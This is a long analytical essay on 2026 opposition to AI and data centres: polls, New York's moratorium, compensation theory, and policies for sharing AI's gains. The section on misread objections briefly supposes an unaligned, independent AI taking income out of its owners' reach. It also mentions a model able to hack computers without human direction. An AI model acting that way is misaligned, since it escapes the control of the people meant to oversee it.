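|---|---|---|
| Road or highway | 53% | 48% |
| Warehouse | 50% | 44% |
| Shopping mall | 49% | 42% |
| Train station | 45% | 43% |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 36% | 35% |
| Data centre | 37% | 26% |

Support fell for every kind of development, but most for data centres, and opposition to them rose from 28% to 46%.

The pledge may still have slowed the growth of opposition, but few people trusted it. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a May poll in which only 15% of voters thought a voluntary commitment was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. A law would make the promise more secure, as the trust fund would in the call-centre example.

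Voters respond to practical improvements, at least in a poll. When the Rainey Center told them that modern data centres recycle their water, net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) rose by 31 points. A rise of that size requires only about 15 in every hundred people to switch from opposition to support. But they heard this from a pollster, and might change their minds again after hearing from a neighbour who opposes the project.

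### Two local decisions

In April 2026 Prince William County in Virginia gave up on one of the country's largest data centre projects, a plan for as many as 37 buildings on 1,700 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. The Spokesman-Review reports that the county's board of supervisors dropped its years-long legal defence of the zoning changes the project needed. By then only 35% of Virginia voters were comfortable with a new data centre in their community, though the industry had support from both parties as recently as 2023.

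Someone who opposed the project because it would be next to a battlefield did not need an opinion about AI, since 37 ordinary warehouses would spoil the same view. They were objecting to a local harm that is hard to compensate for, even with lower electricity bills.

The town of Jay, Maine, by contrast, approved a data centre at its closed mill. According to Caltech, the governor then vetoed a statewide moratorium because it had no exemption for the project. Jay had an empty industrial site and had lost an employer, so it gave up less land and had more use for the jobs. A lack of other work may give a town like Jay the most to gain from a data centre, though in 1830 it gave labourers the most to lose from threshing machines. In both cases, the technology's effect on local incomes could explain how people received it.

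### New York's pause

In New York, State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles first proposed a three-year statewide pause on new data centres. On 4 June 2026 the legislature passed a shorter one, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the bill would put a one-year stop on permits for data centres that use at least 20 megawatts at their peak, roughly as much electricity as 8,000 to 18,000 homes use. It would also set lasting rules on efficiency, labour, electricity rates and benefits for the host community, including for existing data centres.

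Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it at once. In June she said that communities should be "benefiting enormously" from data centres, according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). On 14 July she imposed a narrower pause by executive order, the first statewide moratorium in the country:

| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre covered | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
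| What stops | Permits for large data centres | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| How long | One year | Until the state completes an environmental study |

Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but her order pausing permits for large data centres sets no deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). In August Senator Kristen Gonzalez urged her to also sign the stricter bill that Gonzalez had sponsored and legislators had passed. Hochul won re-election in November. On 2 December the bill had still not reached her desk, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

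The politicians mainly gave local harms as their reasons. According to King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, Hochul said that progress shouldn't bring "a higher utility bill", water shortages or noise. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, Gonzalez mentioned bills, natural resources and pollution. She also objected to who had control, complaining that technology companies had been "writing their own rules" and saying she wanted to put New Yorkers "in the driver's seat".

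Campaigners also complained about who gains. An organiser quoted in Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) said New Yorkers would not pay "while Big Tech rakes in the riches". The environmental coalition NY Renews (2026) said data centres "threaten our jobs", an objection to AI more than to the buildings.

The bill's rules on how data centres should pay for electricity and support their neighbours fit the politicians' stated reasons. Legislators who wanted to keep AI out of New York would have little use for such rules. But Hochul's order exempts data centres used mainly for purposes such as medical care or education. Since these need as much power as any others of the same size, the exemption makes sense only if it also matters what the computers are used for.

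### Whether people object to the building or to AI

Most people who oppose data centres object to them even in other states, so their concerns go beyond local noise and loss of land. In ABC News' October poll, two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Living near one does not seem to make people more hostile. Fortune reports that Pew found little difference by distance, and in the Politico poll, 53% of people within a mile of a data centre would support another, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that this gap exists because city dwellers are more used to data centres.

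The August poll by Public First tested the role of AI more directly by asking about different uses:

| Build more of this in America? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres for online banking, video and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Data centres for government data | 37% | 26% |
| Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centres for training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Net support was 20 points lower for data centres used to train AI than for those used for banking and video. Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, concludes that developers are facing an argument about "how fast to move on AI" rather than ordinary resistance to a large building.

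AI is probably part of the explanation, but the 20-point difference may exaggerate its importance. People may imagine that data centres for AI are bigger and use more power, in which case the difference also reflects the effects they expect on the local area. Offices use little power whoever works in them, and the difference there was much smaller, with net support of +5 for the AI laboratory's offices and +10 for an ordinary office complex in people's own communities. This comparison is rough because people tend to be more favourable to buildings that are not near them.

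In a 2025 survey described by the Salata Institute, a climate institute at Harvard, people rated nearby projects from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centres scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for warehouses. Expected effects on quality of life predicted support nearly three times as well as any other factor, including electricity prices. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, says people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. Another university study reaches a different conclusion.

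The National Security Institute in Virginia later ran a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the other facilities but judged the whole AI industry when they considered a data centre. Both studies could be right, because opinion changed a great deal between them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that by March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant.

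Few opponents of data centres give AI itself as their reason. When Gallup asked them to explain their views in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, 22% the local quality of life, 20% the cost of living and 14% negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Respondents had no obvious reason to hide a dislike of AI from a pollster, though some people who dislike it may find water an easier argument to make at a public meeting.

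Opposition to data centres can also grow without a change in how people feel about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months of 2026 while views of AI held steady. News about electricity bills and local campaigns could have caused the rise, as could people learning what data centres are for. In January, about a quarter of Americans did not know what a data centre was or gave a wrong answer about its main function. Someone who had disliked AI for years might have begun to oppose data centres only after learning that AI depends on them.

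## What each kind of objection implies for legitimacy and policy

A government that wants to respond to opposition to AI has to know what people object to. New York's pause on data centre permits, for example, does not help a translator whose employer has used AI to cut her pay. The government also has to decide how much people's objections should count, because almost any new technology leaves somebody worse off. A decision is *legitimate* if the people who lose by it still have good reason to accept it.

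### When the winners could pay the losers

Economists often judge a change by the *Kaldor–Hicks criterion*, which counts it as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. If they do, the result is a *Pareto improvement*, which makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

The criterion came out of an argument about the Corn Laws. When Parliament repealed them in 1846, bread became cheaper and landowners stood to lose rent. As *Welfare Economics* recounts, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the country's gain outweighed the landowners' loss only if everybody counted equally in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no grounds to assume this. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they could avoid the assumption by asking only whether the winners could more than compensate the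 losers.

In the invented call centre, the owner gains $1.5 million a year. If the 50 dismissed workers find jobs at $25,000 a year, they lose a total of $750,000 a year. The change then passes the test because the owner could replace all their lost pay and still keep $750,000. It passes even if the owner pays them nothing. If the workers find no other work, they lose $2 million a year and the change fails, unless the AI supplier makes at least $500,000 a year in profit.

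The obvious objection is that a payment the losers never receive gives them no reason to consent. If a worker is $15,000 a year poorer, it doesn't help that the owner could have made up the difference. *Harming Irreparably* criticises economists on these grounds for promoting financial liberalisation when they knew it would harm many people, often the most vulnerable.

Defenders of the criterion can answer that a society that accepts every change that meets it will grow richer, and that people who lose from one change will gain from others. This argument is fair when losses are small and fall on different people each time, but it was little use to a hand-loom weaver who had lost three-quarters of his income and had perhaps 20 years left to work.

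The criterion also requires every loss to have a price. Suppose 49 of the dismissed workers would accept $15,000 a year, and one who thinks no machine should take calls from the bereaved would accept no less than $1 million. Together they want $1.735 million, which is more than the owner gains, so a single objection of principle makes the change fail the criterion. Economists can avoid this by counting only lost earnings, as in the calculation above, but that values the objection of principle at zero.

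*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax that would fund the payments. Workers whose skills AI complements pay the tax, and the money restores the wages of workers whom AI can replace. The rate starts at zero, rises as the replaceable workers' wages fall, and depends on the size of each group. For example, suppose AI cuts the pay of 100 people from $40,000 to $34,000 and raises the pay of 200 others from $60,000 to $70,000. Covering the $600,000 shortfall would require a 4.3% tax on the pay of the 200. If only 100 people had gained, the rate would be 8.6%. Those 100 would still be better off than before AI, though they might not see it that way.

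### Why a promise of payment may not hold

A government or employer that promises compensation may stop paying once the new technology is in place. Economists call this a *commitment problem*. A court can enforce a contract between two companies, but no higher authority can make a government keep its promises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes how this problem can make a ruling elite's promises of reform worthless, because the elite has an incentive to break them later.

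The problem can also lead people to block a technology that would enrich the whole country. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a group with the power to keep out a new technology may do so, rather than let it in and tax the profits, because the group may lose its power and with it the ability to tax.

Their model has a ruler who owns a monopoly and can block a rival with a better technology. The ruler blocks it if:

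(q − s) × T + Π − s × R > C

Here q is the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking the technology, and s is the chance after allowing it. T is what the ruler earns from being in power, Π is the monopoly's profit, R is the tax the ruler could collect from the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

Let T be 40, Π 10, R 15 and C 5. If the ruler is certain to stay in power either way, q and s are both 1 and the left side is −5, so the ruler lets the rival in and taxes it. If the new technology is just as profitable but halves the ruler's chance of staying in power, s is 0.5 and the left side is 22.5, so the ruler blocks it.

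Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British and German landowners did not resist industrialisation, although it threatened their incomes, because they expected to keep their political power. The German landowners later used that power to win protection for their crops. Russian and Austro-Hungarian elites expected to lose power, so they held industry back. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation for this difference speculative.

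The model is about rulers, and the paper mentions the Luddites as people who lost income but lacked the power to stop the machines. But the model also helps explain the behaviour of workers who have some power. A dockworkers' union could accept generous payments in return for letting employers automate a port, then find ten years later that it can't defend those payments because a strike no longer stops the ships. Paying everything in advance would protect the workers, but they could then take the money and still resist the machines, which is one reason the 1960 dock agreement let employers withhold money when men stopped work.

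*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that when people win concessions by threatening disorder, the promises made to them are not credible once the threat has passed. English farmers, for example, cut labourers' wages again after the riots of 1830. The remedy it describes is to build the promise into institutions such as the right to vote, constitutional social rights, or benefits that rise automatically in a slump, and it calls the welfare state "a commitment technology" in this sense.

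Institutional guarantees can also fail. Zimbabwe's 1980 independence settlement reserved a fifth of the seats in parliament for the white minority for seven years, and the government abolished those seats in 1987, as soon as it could. A law compensating displaced workers would similarly last only while enough voters wanted to keep it.

AI could make such a coalition harder to hold together. Balcazar points out in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too* that automation helps some workers and harms others. A production-line assembler in the United States earns about 70% as much as a machine specialist, who does better by working than by joining a strike. Balcazar contrasts this with the "massive solidarity" of the Luddites. That is an exaggeration, since only a few thousand people took part, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on the comparison. If well-paid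 staff gain from AI while others lose their jobs, those who lose out may have few allies when someone proposes cutting their payments.

### A say in the decision

Even secure payments would not satisfy everybody. Some people have a control grievance, meaning they object to having had no part in the decision. On the *procedural* view of legitimacy, they can reasonably refuse to accept that decision, however well it treats them.

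In October 2026 Daron Acemoglu made a similar argument about AI as a whole in a series of posts, and the economist Joshua Gans answered each one. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints both sides. Acemoglu argues that if AI will shape everyone's future, then "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". He lists the usual reasons for leaving the decision to experts: politics is too polarised, most people don't understand AI well enough, competition restrains AI companies, and their leaders are ethical. He finds much of this unconvincing, partly because big challenges sometimes bring a divided country together.

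National democracy would still leave out most of the people affected. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, notes that a US government order restricting access to some of Anthropic's models showed that Europeans could lose advanced AI overnight. They had no vote on the order, or on the risks that American companies decide are acceptable.

Survey evidence suggests that people care about who makes the rules for AI, but less than they care about what the rules are for. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in seven countries preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies, except for AI in the workplace, where they had no clear preference. Overall, this preference was only about a quarter as large as their preference for safety over innovation. The experiment didn't include the option of giving workers or citizens a direct say, so it is a weak test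 of the procedural view. It does give a reason to worry about leaving decisions to experts, because people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did.

The main argument against requiring consent is that it could stop almost any change. If everyone who stood to lose had a veto, landowners could have kept the Corn Laws and hand spinners could have kept out the spinning machines that created so much work for weavers. Acemoglu and Robinson's railway figures suggest how much harm a veto can do. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and Russia only 501.

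But the rulers who held up those railways answered to hardly anyone, so the example supports giving more people a say at least as well as it supports giving fewer people a veto. Workers can also have a say without a veto, as when they vote and lose, or bargain with an arbitrator to settle the dispute. In a simple vote, though, the people who gain may outnumber the people who lose. Millions of customers might vote for cheaper phone calls at the expense of 50 people, who would have had their say and still have no income. A fair procedure therefore doesn't remove the case for compensation.

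### Policies that share the gains

Different policies suit different objections:

| Objection | Policies that address it | What they leave unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Owners keep too much | Taxes, public wealth funds, dividends | Loss of work, lack of control, danger |
| Workers lose income | Wage insurance, retraining | Who keeps the profits |
| Workers have no say | Bargaining rights | Effects on people outside the workplace |
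| AI does the job badly | Tests and minimum standards | Use of AI that works well |
| A use is wrong in itself | A ban on that use | Every other use |
| AI is dangerous | Safety rules, pauses | Who owns AI and profits from it |

A public wealth fund would collect part of the profit directly. Senator Sanders has proposed putting 50% of the big AI companies' stock into one. The fund's payments would depend on how much the companies earn and distribute. If they made $100 billion a year after tax and distributed $40 billion, the fund would receive $20 billion, or about $59 for each of 340 million Americans. A dividend of $1,000 each would take $340 billion a year. Companies that spend most of their income on computers may pay no dividends for years, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay anyone.

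Governments could tax AI instead, and the choice of tax affects how long the revenue lasts. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey proposals that include taxes on robots, computing power and tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. They expect that if AI can do every economically valuable task, nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots.

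An invented economy shows why this affects the choice:

| | Now | After AI doubles output |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |
| Revenue from a 20% tax on wages | 12 | 8 |
| Revenue from a 20% tax on capital income | 8 | 32 |

A government that funded a basic income by taxing wages would have less to pay out as more people came to need it. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour a basic income funded by taxes on capital, or *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a stake in the capital itself. Ownership is now very unequal. On a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), they cite 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and more than 0.9 for company shareholdings.

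A stake that people own may be harder to take away than a yearly payment, so basic capital could ease the commitment problem. But people who need money could sell their stake, and ownership would become concentrated again unless the law prevented such sales. Countries that own little AI face a different obstacle, because much of the income they want to share goes to foreigners. If they tax that income too heavily, the owners may stop supplying them with AI.

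### Policies that cover the losses

A fund that pays every citizen the same amount would do little for the people AI harms most. *Wage insurance* pays people who move to a worse-paid job part of the difference in wages for a limited time. If it covered half the difference, a call-centre worker who went from $40,000 to $25,000 would receive $7,500 a year. For all 50 workers, that comes to $375,000 a year, a quarter of what the owner saves. The government could collect this money from companies that automate. The proposed tax on machine-dressed cloth in Yorkshire would have worked the same way.

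Wage insurance encourages people to take a new job quickly, but it pays nothing to those who can't find one. Retraining may help them if it leads to a job that AI won't soon be able to do. It is understandably popular in experiments, since it offers people work as well as money. But the promise of work is also the easiest to break unnoticed, because a government can pay for every course it announced and still leave the students unemployed.

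### Bargaining over the use of AI

Bargaining rights address grievances about control more directly. A contract can require an employer to consult staff before introducing AI, or let staff decide when to use it. These rights also make other promises more credible, because workers who keep the right to bargain can defend what they have already won.

Even successful bargaining has limits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that automate more than is good for them as a group. A dismissed worker spends less, which hurts other businesses, and the company that dismissed her bears only a little of that cost. If workers negotiate severance pay, automation becomes less attractive and companies do less of it. But the payments would have to replace the workers' whole income to eliminate the excess automation.

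Companies also can't solve this problem by agreeing among themselves to hold back, because in the model each one gains by automating whether or not the others keep the agreement. Only a tax or a law could stop them. This conclusion depends on how much the displaced workers' spending falls, and it would fall only a little if most of them quickly found jobs that paid as well.

### Acemoglu's case for complementing workers

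Taxes and insurance accept the technology as it is and move money afterwards. Acemoglu wants to change what companies build, so that there are fewer losses to make up. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker AI*, define pro-worker technologies as ones that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". They distinguish five kinds of technology:

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
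|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Creates new tasks | Ethernet and fibre optics | Rises |
| Lets new people do expert work | Blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, experts may lose |

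Only technologies that create new tasks are clearly good for workers by this definition. A better cable stripper lets an electrician wire more houses in a week, but if every electrician has one, the price of wiring a house may fall.

Acemoglu developed the argument in an essay for the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*, which news sites picked up in October 2026. He argues that AI finds patterns in vast amounts of data, while people learn from a few examples and from one another, so combining them makes more sense than having one imitate the other. Instead of replacing teachers, for instance, developers could give them a tool that predicts where a pupil will struggle.

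According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he thinks businesses and developers reinforce each other's focus on automation. Businesses expect to be offered automation tools and plan around them. Developers see those plans, conclude there is little demand for anything else, and build more automation tools. The pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, also encourages automation. MIT Sloan quotes him calling it "the enemy of pro-worker AI".

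Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the essay, lists four policies:

- Tax labour and capital at the same rate.
- Subsidise projects that demonstrate pro-worker AI.
- Tax digital advertising, to weaken the business model of the dominant technology companies.
- Create markets where experts can sell high-quality data.

Suppose a worker costs $40,000 plus a 10% payroll tax, and untaxed software that does the same job costs $42,000. The employer saves $2,000 by buying the software, even though it costs more than the worker before tax. If the tax change made the two rates equal, the employer would keep the worker. If the software cost $10,000 per dismissed worker, as in the call centre, the employer would buy it even at equal rates.

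The February brief gives a longer list of nine directions, including competition law, prizes for useful inventions, a voice for workers, and protection against "expertise theft", in which companies use people's skills and creative work without their control. It doesn't estimate what any of them would cost. Acemoglu says the most important step is a change of perspective rather than a single policy. This makes the plan hard to evaluate, because nobody can say how much automation a given amount of money would turn into something better.

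In a separate post, Gans complains that after reading the paper he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. The five categories give a partial answer, but three of them have unclear effects on workers, and a company can use the same program in more than one way. The brief also recommends looser licensing rules so that more people can do expert work with AI's help. That could raise a nurse's pay and lower a doctor's, so even a pro-worker policy can leave some workers with a grievance about income.

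A deeper problem is that workers can complement AI only while they do something it can't. Growiec and colleagues describe this with a formula for the mental work, S, that people (H) and AI produce together. With equal weights it is:

S = (½ × H^ω + ½ × AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The number ω measures how easily one can replace the other. Let H be 1 and AI be 100:

| | S with people | S without people |
|---|---|---|
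| ω = −1, AI is a tool | 1.98 | 0 |
| ω = 1, AI is a full substitute | 50.5 | 50 |

When AI is a tool, even a large amount of it produces nothing without workers to use it, so they can demand a large share of the output. Acemoglu's plan suits this case. If AI can fully replace workers, they add almost nothing to output, and sharing out capital is the more suitable policy.

Acemoglu thinks full substitution is a long way off. Two years before the essay he estimated that AI would be able to automate about 20% of the work in the American economy by the end of the decade, and that businesses would automate about a quarter of that within ten years:

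20% × ¼ = 5% of work

He accepts that AI models have since improved much faster than he and many others expected. The estimate may therefore be too low, though he still expects businesses to take a long time to turn better models into useful products. Because a government can't be sure which of the two cases it will face, it has a reason to start on both kinds of policy.

Pro-worker AI would also preserve work that people value for its own sake, which payments can't do. In August, Acemoglu (2026) wrote in *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale* that he had joined thousands of economists and AI researchers in signing "We Must Act Now", a statement to policymakers and technology leaders.

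### Limits, safety rules and pauses

Someone who doubts that AI gives good medical advice might accept a rule that keeps it out of clinics until it makes fewer mistakes than doctors. Someone who thinks that only a human should hear a confession or decide to kill would want a ban however accurate AI became. Such bans could cover only the few uses that many people find repugnant and leave the rest of the economy alone.

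Addressing the fear that AI is dangerous requires rules on developers. Riso reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to assess advanced models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies have also acted on their own. OpenAI paused work on an experimental model after the model proved able to hack computers without human direction. Anthropic suggested that development might need to slow down, then released its most powerful model shortly afterwards.

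Riso's examples show why a worried person might not rely on voluntary restraint. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on, so each company has a reason to break an agreement to stop, as in the model of automation. New York's pause is compulsory, but it covers only permits for data centres in that state. Developers can build elsewhere, so the pause does little to limit what AI can do.

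Gans and Acemoglu disagree about how far limits should go. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe areas and treat it more like an artificial pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that this would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, as it does with badly behaved people. He admits he is biased, because such limits could shut out an AI start-up he supports.

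His approach makes sense for mistakes that people can notice and correct, such as a chatbot giving students wrong answers. It is much less reassuring for a system that could cause a disaster before anyone had time to learn from its mistakes. The disagreement is therefore largely about which kind of mistake AI will make, and knowing how large the gains are or who receives them would not settle that.

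### What happens when a government misreads an objection

A government that treats fear of dangerous AI as a complaint about money will spend a great deal without reassuring the people who are afraid. Growiec and colleagues' proposals are for a world in which advanced AI is *aligned*, meaning that it does what people want. A tax on the AI's owners assumes that they control it, which may not be true if the AI is unaligned. Growiec and colleagues note that income taken by an independent AI would be as far out of reach for a country's people as income that goes abroad.

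Sharing the profits could make the danger harder to control. A household that receives $1,000 a year from AI companies has a reason to vote against a pause that would reduce that payment. A government that owns half of those companies would be regulating its own source of income. But half the stock would carry half the votes, which a cautious government could use to insist on safety tests. The effect of public ownership on safety would depend on how the fund voted.

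The opposite mistake is to answer a grievance about income with a pause. If governments stopped companies from developing more powerful models, the call centre's existing AI would still answer half the calls. The owner would keep the $1.5 million, and the 50 workers would still be out of work. A pause might give other workers time to retrain, but the same companies would still own the best models, and it could protect their lead from new competitors.

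Some opponents want both problems dealt with together. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) argues that managing AI's dangers, which it says include severe disruption to jobs, will mean confronting the industry's concentrated power. If a few companies are rich enough to defeat safety laws, spreading their wealth and influence could make AI safer. But companies with more competitors might also take more risks to get ahead, so breaking up the industry would not reliably reassure someone who fears superintelligence.

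Technology companies may also misread opposition as a failure to explain themselves. The Atlantic warns that companies misunderstand the backlash if they expect a change of message to end it. Better communication can correct a false belief about electricity bills, but it can't help someone who correctly expects to lose their job.

### Whether the label makes opposition more legitimate

Historians such as Hobsbawm made the Luddites look more reasonable by arguing that they were bargaining over their livelihoods. Writers who call AI opposition distributional often make today's protesters look more reasonable in the same way. The label has a practical advantage, because a company can negotiate with people who want a larger share, whereas people who reject a technology altogether sound impossible to satisfy.

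But calling an objection distributional can also make it sound selfish. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a common theory in which powerful interest groups block new technology "to protect their economic rents", meaning income above what they could earn in a competitive market. Dockworkers who earn $126,000 a year and refuse automation fit that description at least as well as that of workers defending themselves against exploitation. Both descriptions treat the objection as distributional but differ on whether the workers deserve what they have.

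An objection to what AI can do can be more reasonable than an objection about money. If advanced AI has a serious chance of killing large numbers of people, someone who opposes it for that reason has a stronger case than someone who wants a bigger bonus. The strength of that case depends on the evidence of danger, not on the person's income. Objections of principle are harder to check, but societies accept many rules that apply no matter how much someone would pay to be exempt, such as the ban on selling votes.

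The worry that the label is used to dismiss what people say is well founded in some cases. In Pew's open-ended answers, the leading worry was that AI weakens human abilities and connections. A commentator who calls this a disguised complaint about capitalism claims to know the respondents' minds better than they do. An investor who calls workers' worries about their wages a "Luddite idea" makes the reverse mistake, treating a concern about pay as a fear of machines. The dispute over "AI populism" has the same weakness, since both sides claim to describe what millions of people really mean.

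People can be wrong about their own motives, and some choose the argument most likely to win, as opponents of data centres may do when they talk about water. It is still reasonable to start from the reason someone gives and revise that view only on evidence, such as whether they accept a secure payment. If nobody has offered a worker such a payment, there is no good reason to assume she would take it.
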